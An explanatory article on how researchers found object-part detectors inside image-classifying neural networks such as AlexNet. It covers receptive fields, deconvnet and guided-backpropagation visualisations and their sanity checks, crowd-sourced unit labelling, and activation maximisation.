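# Object parts in the features of deep image networks, and the visualisation methods that revealed them

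## Image networks, their units and what counts as a part

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns the name of the main thing in it, such as "bicycle", "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than an engineer. It repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

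The labels name whole objects and don't mark parts such as a bicycle's wheels or a cat's ears. Yet when researchers began to look inside these networks in the early 2010s, they found components that responded strongly to wheels across many pictures, and others that responded strongly to heads or legs. Researchers have tried to establish what these components detect, how closely that matches the parts people have words for, and whether the network needs the components to answer correctly. The findings disagree more than one might expect, partly because researchers have meant different things by "part" and "detect".

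### From pixels to a class score

Much of the early evidence comes from one convolutional network design, AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced it. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It is small by present standards, which makes it possible to follow by hand.

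AlexNet's input is a colour picture 227 pixels on a side, represented as a block of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer passes filters over this block. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 11 by 11 for each of the three colours, or 363 in all. The network places the filter over the top-left corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products plus a constant. The sum is large when the pixels match the pattern in the weights, for instance a light stripe beside a dark one. The network repeats this calculation across and down the picture, moving the filter four pixels at a time. This operation, called convolution, produces a 55 by 55 grid of numbers, the filter's feature map, which shows how strongly the pattern is present at each place.

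The same 363 weights serve every position. This greatly reduces the number of weights, as Hadji and Wildes (2018) point out in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* More importantly for parts, it means that a wheel detector, if the network has one, works wherever the wheel is in the picture. A unit is one such detector, that is, one output channel of a layer, applied at every position. Papers also call it a filter or a neuron. AlexNet's first layer has 96 units, so it produces 96 feature maps.

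Two simpler steps follow. Rectification, usually by a function known as ReLU, replaces every negative number in a feature map with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without this or a similar step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution. Pooling then shrinks the map. A 3 by 3 window moves over it two places at a time and keeps only the largest value at each position, which turns a 55 by 55 map into a 27 by 27 one. After pooling, a small shift of the object makes little difference to the numbers, but some information about exact position is lost.

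The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to pixels, so its units respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. AlexNet repeats this through five convolutional layers, and the fifth has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 feature map. Hadji and Wildes report the usual account, in which early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. Researchers studying part-like units set out to check the claim about parts.

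The last three layers are fully connected and no longer arranged in a grid. Each value in them is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before, and the final layer holds one number per category, the class score. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives it as P_i = exp(a_i) / Σ exp(a_n), where a_i is the score of class i and the sum runs over all classes. For three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

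Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much recent research, first cut the picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. A picture 224 pixels on a side gives 14 by 14, or 196, tokens. The layers then mix the tokens by attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every other token is to it and adds in an average of their contents, weighted by relevance. A single channel can still be treated as a unit, because its values across all the tokens form a 14 by 14 grid that resembles a feature map. But attention can connect any square with any other from the first layer, so a response at one position can depend on any part of the picture.

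### How much of the picture one response covers

The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the region of the input image that can affect that value. In AlexNet's first layer, it is the 11 by 11 pixel square under the filter. It is larger in higher layers because each value depends on several values in the layer below, each with its own receptive field.

Each layer widens the receptive field by (k − 1) times the distance in image pixels between neighbouring inputs, where k is the width of the layer's window. The first pooling step covers three inputs in a row, taken from filter positions four pixels apart, so it widens the field from 11 pixels to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. The pooling window moves two places at a time, so its outputs lie 8 pixels apart. The second convolution has a window of five, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive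 Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula as r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × … × s_{l−1}), where s is the stride, the number of places a layer's window moves at each step.

The table continues the calculation to the end of the convolutional part. The results agree with the sizes that Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) list for a 227-pixel input in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*. The table's last column gives widths that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured in a network of this design in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*.

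| Layer | Window | Distance between inputs (pixels) | Added width | Receptive field | Measured width (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 | 17.9 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 51 | – |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 67 | 36.7 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 99 | 51.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 131 | 60.4 |
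| Convolution 5 | 3 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 163 | – |
| Pooling 5 | 3 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 195 | 70.3 |

A single value in layer 5 can depend on a square 163 pixels wide, which covers about half the picture. A cat's eye 15 pixels across takes up less than one per cent of that square. If a layer-5 unit responds strongly when its square is centred on a cat's face, the response alone does not show whether the cause is the eye, the muzzle, the outline of the whole head, or the head together with the cushion behind it.

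The arithmetic overstates the problem, because pixels in the middle of a receptive field reach the unit by many routes through the layers and pixels at the edge by very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) worked this out for simplified networks in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. If ten layers, each with a window of two and all weights equal to one, are stacked over a single row of pixels, the number of routes from each pixel to the output is a binomial coefficient, 1 for a pixel at the edge and 252 for the pixel in the centre. As layers are added, the influence approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The derivation extends to networks with ReLU only under simplifying assumptions, including that the places where ReLU gives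 zero are independent of the weights. Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field widens during training, so its size in a real network has to be measured.

Zhou and colleagues mapped where each unit is sensitive by covering parts of images. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different place in each copy. They recorded how much the patch changed the unit's response, then averaged the changes over images to make the map. At the last pooling step, the sensitive region was about 70 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 195, though it varied considerably between units. They give no figure for convolution 5, but the figures for neighbouring layers suggest 60 to 70 pixels. A region that size fits a head or a wheel reasonably well, but fits an eye only loosely.

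Long and colleagues replaced each 16-pixel patch of a photograph with the patch, out of at least a million others, whose features in a given layer were most similar. Bicycle tyres were replaced by tyres and a cat's eyes by other animals' eyes, in the right places, although the receptive fields extended far beyond the patches. They also trained simple classifiers to name a marked point on an object, such as a cat's left eye, from the features at that point. Accuracy was 56% with layer-4 features and at best 51% with SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges. Both experiments used the values of all units at a position together, so they show that the features contain fine-grained information about parts, but not that any single unit carries it.

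In later networks, the theoretical receptive field is too large to be informative. Araujo and colleagues compute 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet and 1,311 for Inception v3, both wider than the images these networks take in. In a vision transformer, every token can draw on the whole image from the start. One has to test these models to know which region caused a response.

### Parts with names and parts without

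*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) distinguishes semantic parts from recurrent discriminative patches. A semantic part is a region of an object that people recognise and name, such as a wheel or a beak. A recurrent discriminative patch is a local pattern that appears in many images of a class and helps to identify that class, whether or not the pattern has a name. Training rewards a network for finding discriminative patches, and so for finding semantic parts only where the two coincide.

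An object's semantic parts can differ from the image regions that help a network recognise it. In pictures of bicycles the wheels are large, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found units in AlexNet's fifth layer that had specialised in regions of the wheel, such as its bottom edge. That edge recurs across bicycles and helps to identify them, but nobody would list it among the parts of a bicycle. A bus wheel, by contrast, is a semantic part, but it was often hidden in the study's photographs and contributed little to recognising a bus.

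Zhou and colleagues had already raised this worry, using faces as an example. People single out and name the eyes, nose and mouth because of their functions, but other pieces of a face might be more useful for recognition. Because an object's parts are so closely connected, they argued, an algorithm could divide the object in quite different ways and recognise it about equally well. If that's right, a mismatch between a network's parts and a human list isn't necessarily a fault in the network.

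Researchers usually compare a unit with a list of named parts by measuring overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If two 10 by 10 boxes start in the same place and one moves 5 squares to the right, they share 50 squares and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.4, so this pair would not count. If the box moves only 4 squares, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, which is high enough.

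Average precision (AP) scores a detector over a whole dataset. At each point in a list of its detections, sorted from strongest to weakest, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real instances found so far. AP is the precision averaged over recall levels, so it is high only for a detector that finds most instances with few false alarms.

A unit's receptive field can be too large to locate a part accurately. If the full 163-pixel square of a layer-5 unit is used as the predicted location of a cat's head 60 pixels across, the IoU is only 3,600/26,569, or about 0.14, even when the head is centred. A square part would have to be about 103 pixels wide to pass at 0.4. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that the raw receptive fields could detect only large parts such as torsos, and they had to train a separate step that moved and resized each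 box before smaller parts could be detected. A low score can therefore mean that the unit does not respond to the part, or only that the box drawn around its response was too big.

### Why researchers expected to find parts

Recognising objects by their parts was an established idea well before AlexNet. Around 2000, Pietro Perona's group at the California Institute of Technology developed constellation models, which describe an object class, such as faces, as a handful of small patches, each with a typical appearance, and a probability distribution over their arrangement. The training images had class labels but no marked parts, so the algorithm had to find useful patches itself.

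Deformable part models, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick, McAllester and Ramanan had brought to a mature form by 2010, were among the leading object detectors of their day. Such a model has one coarse template for the whole object and several finer templates for its parts, each attached to a preferred position as if by a spring. The score of a location is the match of the coarse template plus, for each part, its match in its best position minus a penalty for its distance from the preferred position. Here too, the training data had boxes only around whole objects. Some of the learned parts looked like wheels or heads, and others were just convenient chunks of the object.

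A third line of work dropped the object model and looked for patches directly. Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) searched large image collections for mid-level patches that occurred often and could distinguish one kind of image from the rest. They didn't require a patch to be an object part, and many weren't. These are roughly the recurrent discriminative patches that researchers began looking for among the units of networks a few years later.

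All of these systems relied on hand-designed descriptions of local edges. Hadji and Wildes explain that the great change with deep networks was that training produced the description as well as the classifier. A convolutional network has no list of parts and no springs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that it has no explicit mechanism for matching the left eye in one picture with the left eye in another, but suggested that it might be doing so implicitly. This was a natural guess given what had worked before, but it also meant that people already half expected wheels and faces when they first saw pictures of unit responses. That is a reason to be careful with evidence that consists of someone recognising a part in a few images.

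### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a network has a wheel detector can imply three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim about a unit is that it responds to wheels. This claim is about how the unit's output, a number, relates to the pictures it is given. Testing it properly takes many pictures with the wheels marked and many without wheels, because a unit that fires on every wheel but also on every plate and clock is a poor wheel detector. A gallery of the pictures that excite the unit most can't show how many wheels the unit fails to respond to, or what else excites it a little less.

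Another claim is that the classifier relies on the unit's response. A unit can respond reliably to wheels while the later layers give its output almost no weight, or while other units supply the same information. Testing for reliance requires setting the unit's feature map to zero, which is called ablation, and measuring how far the score for "bicycle" falls. The result doesn't show what the unit responds to, since the score can fall just as far for a unit whose pattern nobody can name.

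The remaining claim is that a person who looks at the unit's responses will interpret them correctly. We can test this by asking the person to predict how the unit will respond to pictures they haven't seen. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Someone who had looked only at the cars would have had good evidence for calling it a wheel detector, but would have failed to predict its responses to cats. The unit may detect something all three parts have in common that people don't notice, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest, or it may be what later researchers call a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated patterns.

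## Tracing a unit's response back to image patches

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the images that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of images through the network and ranks them by the highest value each produces in the unit's feature map. The position of that value corresponds to a place in the image, so the researcher can crop each image to the unit's receptive field there. For a fifth-layer unit in AlexNet, the crop is a square up to 163 pixels wide. The top-ranked crops, often nine or ten of them, are the unit's top-activating images.

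The method works for any network, and within its limits its results are hard to dispute, because these patches produced the unit's strongest responses in the collection. If all nine show dogs' faces, the unit's strongest responses go with dogs' faces, at least in these photographs.

But the gallery leaves out nearly everything else about the unit. Its nine images are about 0.02% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later found that judging a unit by its ten strongest images overstates how well it detects a part. The gallery also depends on which photographs are in the dataset. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so a unit that responded to any pale round shape with dark spots could easily end up with a gallery of dogs.

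A crop also doesn't show which of its contents caused the unit's response, whether the cat's eye, its muzzle or the cushion behind it. Researchers developed backward projection to address this problem.

### The deconvnet

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to show which structures inside a patch produced a response. The deconvnet runs the network's operations in reverse, from one chosen activation back to the pixels, and needs no further training.

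An image first goes through the network as usual, except that the program records the position of the largest value in each pooling window, which pooling normally discards. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The researcher then picks one value to explain, such as the peak in the feature map of a fifth-layer unit, and sets all other values in that layer to zero, including those of every other unit. The deconvnet then works back down through the layers, repeating three operations.

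The deconvnet unpools at each layer where the network pooled. Suppose a pooling window held the values 1, 5, 2 and 0. Pooling passed on the 5, and the switch recorded that it came from the second position. If a value of 0.8 then arrives from the layer above, unpooling puts 0.8 in the second position and zeros in the other three. Unpooling is only an approximate inverse because pooling discarded the 1, 2 and 0.

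The next step, rectification, sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps never contain negative values after a ReLU, so reconstructions of those maps shouldn't either.

The last operation is filtering. In the forward pass, a filter multiplies each value in its window by a weight and adds the products. To reverse this, the method multiplies the filter's output value by each of those weights and puts the products back in the corresponding places in the window. It adds the contributions from overlapping windows and different filters. In practice this is another convolution, with each filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The result is an estimate of the activity in the layer below, and the three steps repeat until they reach the pixels.

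The switches come from one image, so the projection looks like a fragment of that image in which the structures that contributed more to the response stand out more. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the projection is not a sample from a model of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, since the procedure does not generate new images.

They applied the method to a close variant of AlexNet, which they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5, they published the nine strongest responses in the validation set, each as a projection and as a crop of the original image. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and one responded to printed text. Fourth-layer units were more class-specific, with one responding to dogs' faces and another to birds'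 legs. In the fifth layer they saw entire objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

For one fifth-layer unit, the nine crops seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background, not the foreground objects. Someone with only the crops would probably have called the unit uninterpretable or invented a theme based on the foreground objects.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to see roughly when features develop during training. They projected the strongest response of randomly chosen units back to the image at several stages, and found that patterns in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop.

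The figure shows a random subset of units, which largely addresses the concern that they were picked because they looked good. But Zeiler and Fergus chose and named the examples in the text by eye, and they don't report how many fourth-layer units had a nameable part in common across their nine patches. The "dogs' faces and birds' legs" examples therefore show that such units exist, but not how common they are.

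The projections helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet by revealing artefacts in its second layer, which they traced to the large four-pixel steps of the first layer. They shortened the steps to two pixels and shrank the filters from 11 pixels to 7, and the network classified images more accurately. They also checked the projections directly by covering the structure that a projection showed. The unit's response dropped sharply, although they illustrate this with only three images.

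### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that a deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as the gradient of a unit's response with respect to the image's pixels. The gradient for each pixel is the rate at which the response would change if that pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, which programmers already used to train neural networks, computes it for all pixels in one backward pass.

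Simonyan and colleagues compared backpropagation with the deconvnet operation by operation and found that they differ only at the ReLU. Both go back through a convolution by convolving with the flipped filter. At a pooling window, a small change to an input affects the output only if that input is the largest, so backpropagation sends the gradient only to that input's position, which is also where the deconvnet's switch sends its signal. At a ReLU, backpropagation passes the signal wherever the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, since a unit that was off doesn't react to small changes. The deconvnet passes the signal wherever the signal itself is positive, whatever the ReLU's input was.

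The gradient has a more definite meaning than the deconvnet's picture, but it looks worse, often like coloured static. It still contains information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients of class scores to draw boxes around objects and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their system, had been trained on marked boxes.

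Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed a third rule because their network had no pooling, and therefore no switches. The deconvnet produced clear patterns for the first three layers even without an input image, but nothing recognisable for higher layers. They attributed this to the greater invariance of higher units, which respond to many different arrangements that no single picture can represent, while a low-level unit responds to more or less one pattern. To get a sensible projection from a higher unit, one has to base it on a particular image.

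Their solution, guided backpropagation, combines the two existing rules. It passes a signal through a ReLU only if the forward input was positive and the signal from above is positive as well. Here are the three rules applied to three values in one layer:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Signal from above | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient (forward input must be positive) | −2 | 0 | 4 |
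| Deconvnet (signal must be positive) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation (both must be positive) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At B, the ReLU's input was negative, so its output was zero and added nothing to the response, but the deconvnet still passes a signal of 3 back through it. At A, the ReLU was active and lowered the response. The gradient keeps that signal as −2, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation remove it. Only the ReLU at C was active and raised the response, so guided backpropagation keeps only C's signal.

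Deleting negative signals makes the pictures cleaner, but it also removes the evidence of anything that works against the response. If a unit responded to wheels except where there was a face nearby, guided backpropagation would show the wheel but not the face's effect. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is also no longer the gradient of anything. They also state that a projection that relies on switches is tied to one image and "does not directly visualize learned features".

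Judged by eye, the new rule, guided backpropagation, produced much better images than the deconvnet. Springenberg and colleagues added pooling layers to their trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without these layers, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training was a little unfair to the deconvnet, so they repeated the comparison on a network that had pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner images. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs and took the sharpness of guided backpropagation as a sign of progress in the field.

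### Projections from untrained networks

The sharpness of a visualisation is a poor guide to how well it explains a network's response. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) fed a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer convolutional network, after giving it random weights, so that it couldn't recognise anything. The gradient was noise, as it should be for such a network, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both produced finely detailed images of the cat.

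Nie and colleagues explain this with a very small network, which has one layer of random filters, a ReLU, and random weights leading to a score. An image patch is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension per number. A filter gets through the ReLU if it points at least slightly the same way as the patch, and guided backpropagation adds up the filters that got through. Because the filters are random, their components perpendicular to the patch tend to cancel out, while their components along the patch add up. If the filter weights come from a standard normal distribution, the average of the filters that got through is about 0.8 along the patch's direction and zero along every perpendicular direction, which makes it a paler copy of the patch. The same thing happens at every position, and the copies together make up the image.

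About half of the random weights leading to the score are negative, so the plain gradient subtracts about as many filters as it adds and ends up as noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the remaining filters add up instead of cancelling.

The theorem is that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input as the number of filters grows. If the filters are small, the number needn't be very large. Nie and colleagues estimated that roughly a thousand or fewer colour filters 3 pixels wide are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network, where each hidden value depends on the whole image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden values than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

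On this account, the deconvnet should not recover the input image, because it adds up all the filters whether or not they passed the ReLU. In the small network it did produce noise, but when Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, the cat in the input image reappeared. The largest value in a pooling window nearly always comes from a place where the filter responded, so the switches bring in the selection that the deconvnet's ReLU rule leaves out. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) had already described the switches as crucial to the deconvnet, and *Tunnel Effect in CNNs* reports that a decoder could reconstruct an image from the switch positions without any feature values. Much of what a deconvnet picture shows may therefore come from the switches, whichever unit the researcher started from.

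In a trained VGG-16, the projections left out much of the background, so Nie and colleagues call them partial recoveries of the image. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as smooth ones without edges, so those patches are missing from the picture. The choice of class score hardly affected the projection. For example, starting from "tabby" gave almost the same picture as starting from classes picked at random. Over 10,000 images, the gradient changed much more from one class to another than either of the other methods did. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the other two pictures.

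Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the same suspicion in two general ways. A saliency map shows how much each region of an image matters to the network's output. In the first test, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. Gradient maps changed as more layers were randomised, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout. In the second test, they trained small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with the labels shuffled. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. A classical edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced images strikingly similar to those from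 guided backpropagation.

These experiments concern class scores, but older work gives more direct evidence about units inside the network. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) asked whether such reversed networks are useful for visualising individual neurons. Their answer was partly negative, because the picture depended mainly on what the forward pass had recorded about the image and less on which neuron they had selected.

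This criticism has limits. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the deconvnet. They offer their tests as a way to match methods to tasks, not as "a verdict on existing methods", and they allow that a map which doesn't depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture. Their results also differ somewhat from those of Nie and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues report no change in guided backpropagation when they randomise Inception v3, but in VGG-16 Nie and colleagues saw the background return when they randomised a middle layer and the picture blur when they randomised the first. Going by the VGG-16 results, the pictures depend at least on the trained convolutional layers.

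Part of the explanation for trained networks also doesn't apply to units in lower layers. Nie and colleagues found that any two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had very similar weight distributions, so projections from them looked almost the same. Every class score mixes thousands of these neurons. A projection from a fourth-layer unit starts below that layer and passes through the unit's own filter first, so it could depend more on the unit, though this doesn't prove that it does.

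Zeiler and Fergus report that the deconvnet's projections for the grass unit showed the grass but not the foreground objects. If the deconvnet had only copied the patches, the objects should have appeared too. This is evidence for the method, but it isn't decisive, because grass is full of fine edges and trained filters pass edges on regardless of which unit is projected. To settle the question, one would want projections of the same nine patches from several other units.

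These results do not affect the galleries of image patches beside the projections, because the forward pass alone determined which nine patches excited the dog-face unit most. They do undermine inferring that the unit responds to the eyes and nose from seeing them in the projection. The projection suggests which features might matter, but testing whether the unit responds to the eyes requires covering them in the image and checking whether its response drops.

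### Asking other people to name the units

Zhou and colleagues used no backward pass, and they left the naming to people with no stake in the result. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, from 2.4 million photographs without object labels.

They chose which piece of each picture to show people by using the receptive fields they had measured, which they found by covering parts of the images that activated each unit most strongly. Before averaging the maps from different images, they shifted each map to put the unit's peak at the centre. They filled the covering patch with random pixels instead of plain grey because, as Grün and colleagues explain, convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, and the edges of a plain square may themselves excite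 units. The procedure is simple but slow, since mapping a single unit with ten images and about 5,000 positions per image takes some 50,000 passes through the network.

Zhou and colleagues used these measured receptive fields to cut out the region of each image where the unit was active. They then showed the 60 strongest cut-outs for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The worker described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit it, and classified it as a simple element or colour, a material or texture, a region or surface, an object part, an object, or a scene. As a check, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative responses, and a worker who failed to mark them couldn't submit the task. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme.

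About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, which means that more than 45 of a unit's 60 strongest images fitted the best theme a worker could offer. For the remaining units, at least a quarter of these images did not fit. In the scene network's last pooling layer, precision was 96% for a unit labelled "legs" and 84% for one labelled "lamps", but only 60% for a "dinner table" unit and 54% for a "shrubs" unit.

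Among the units that passed, themes in the early layers were mostly simple elements and colours, and objects and scenes became more common in higher layers. Object parts were more common in the object network than in the scene network, and most common around the fourth convolutional layer. Zeiler and Fergus had noticed dogs' faces and birds' legs in the same layer, and the agreement is some evidence for the pattern because the workers chose the words themselves.

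In the last pooling layer of the object network, 15 of the 256 units had the label "dog", and several more responded to parts of dogs such as bodies and legs. Other labels included wheel, head and animal face. The scene network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, and each lamp unit preferred a different type of lamp. In total, 141 of its 256 units in that layer detected objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 may result from incomplete learning or may form a supplementary code made of textures or parts.

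The network trained on objects had more part units, and the network trained on scenes had more object units. In both cases the units respond to something one level below the labels, since objects make up a scene roughly as parts make up an object. In the scene network, the number of units for each kind of object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for telling one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a set of annotated scenes (0.54).

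There are reasons to discount the workers' labels a little. The task asked for a common theme, which people are good at finding, and it used only the 60 strongest images. Zhou and colleagues also tested some units on 8,220 scenes in which every object had an outline and a name, and the results were very uneven. Average precision was 81.1% for beds, 47.2% for buildings, 22.9% for fireplaces and 12.7% for wardrobes. Zhou and colleagues regard the high scores as strong evidence that these units detect objects, and for beds that seems right. But the wardrobe unit got its name from its strongest images, and its low score over whole scenes shows that such images can make a unit look like a much better detector than it is.

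### The same methods on vision transformers

Sorting images by response works on a vision transformer without any changes. Cropping is harder to justify, because with attention the channel may be responding to something outside the cropped square. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation fit these models badly. Standard vision transformers have no max-pooling, so there are no switches to record, and they replace the ReLU with a smoother function, so the masking rules have no exact counterpart. The plain gradient can still be computed.

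*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' test to HiT, a transformer designed to show how each image patch contributes to the classification. The researchers randomised the weights progressively, starting from the layer nearest the output. Once all blocks were randomised, the saliency maps differed greatly from the originals, so HiT passes the test that guided backpropagation failed. However, its maps explain the classification as a whole, so when a wheel stands out in one of them, the map does not show which channels are responsible.

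## Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Galleries and projections can only show patterns that occur in existing photographs, whereas activation maximisation creates a new image. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a blank or random image so that a chosen unit responds more strongly, while the network's weights stay fixed. If a unit responds only to a dog's eyes and nose, the finished picture should contain eyes and a nose, without a background that could be mistaken for part of what the unit responds to.

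Optimising an image only to excite a unit mostly produces coloured static. Researchers obtained recognisable pictures by adding rules about what an image should look like, so some of what these pictures show comes from the rules rather than the unit.

### Climbing towards a stronger response

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, state the task as finding

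x* = argmax_x [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's response to the image x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less acceptable, for instance because some pixels take extreme values. "Argmax" means the image for which the expression in brackets is largest. Researchers call the penalty a regulariser, or a prior, because it expresses what they assume about images in advance.

A unit has a whole feature map, so the researcher has to choose whether to maximise the value at one position or the total over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used the whole map for most of their pictures. Every copy of the pattern that excites the unit then adds to the total, so the picture tends to fill up with copies, and it may be covered in eyes even if the unit needs only one.

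The search itself is a loop, which Qin and colleagues break into four steps:

1. Start with an image x of random pixels.
2. Run it through the network and use backpropagation to compute how the response would change with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a − R. In symbols, x ← x + η(∂a/∂x − ∂R/∂x), where η sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the response hardly rises any more, or for a fixed number of steps.

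A case with two pixels shows what the loop finds. Measure each pixel relative to average brightness, so that a negative value means darker than average. A linear unit with weights (3, −1) responds to the image (x₁, x₂) with 3x₁ − x₂. Let the penalty be 0.5 times the squared length of the image, or 0.5(x₁² + x₂²). The gradient of response minus penalty is then (3 − x₁, −1 − x₂), which is zero only at (3, −1). From a plain grey image and with η = 0.5, each step covers half of the remaining distance:

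| Step | Image | Response | Penalty | Response minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | (2.25, −0.75) | 7.5 | 2.81 | 4.69 |
| 3 | (2.63, −0.88) | 8.75 | 3.83 | 4.92 |
| Limit | (3, −1) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The best image is the unit's own list of weights, its template. Without the penalty there would be no best image, because raising the contrast would increase the response without limit. Doubling the penalty gives (1.5, −0.5), the same pattern at half the contrast. So in this case the penalty affects only the contrast of a pattern set by the unit's weights. The first layer of a real network behaves much like this. In the examples in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the best images for first-layer units are nearly the same as the filters.

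A deep unit's template changes with the image. Each ReLU below the unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the unit's response is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. When the image changes enough to switch some of them, the weights change. Pooling has a similar effect. Suppose a unit takes the larger of two linear responses, 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₂ − x₁. With the same penalty as before, there are two best images, (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The loop ends at the first if the first pixel starts out brighter, and at the second if the second pixel does. These are local optima, images that no small change can improve. A fifth-layer unit in AlexNet has many thousands of ReLUs and pooling operations below it, so different starting images can lead to very different pictures.

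### From image fragments to class pictures

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), three years before AlexNet. Their three-layer networks learned without labels from handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and from patches of natural photographs 12 pixels wide. The researchers rescaled the image after every step, rather than using a penalty, to keep its length at the average for the training examples. For a linear unit, this again gives the template.

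They ran the loop from nine random starting images for each unit and kept the result with the strongest response. To their surprise, most of these starting images led to roughly the same picture. They also tested each unit's picture on the other units in its layer, and found that the pictures were mostly specific to the units they were made for.

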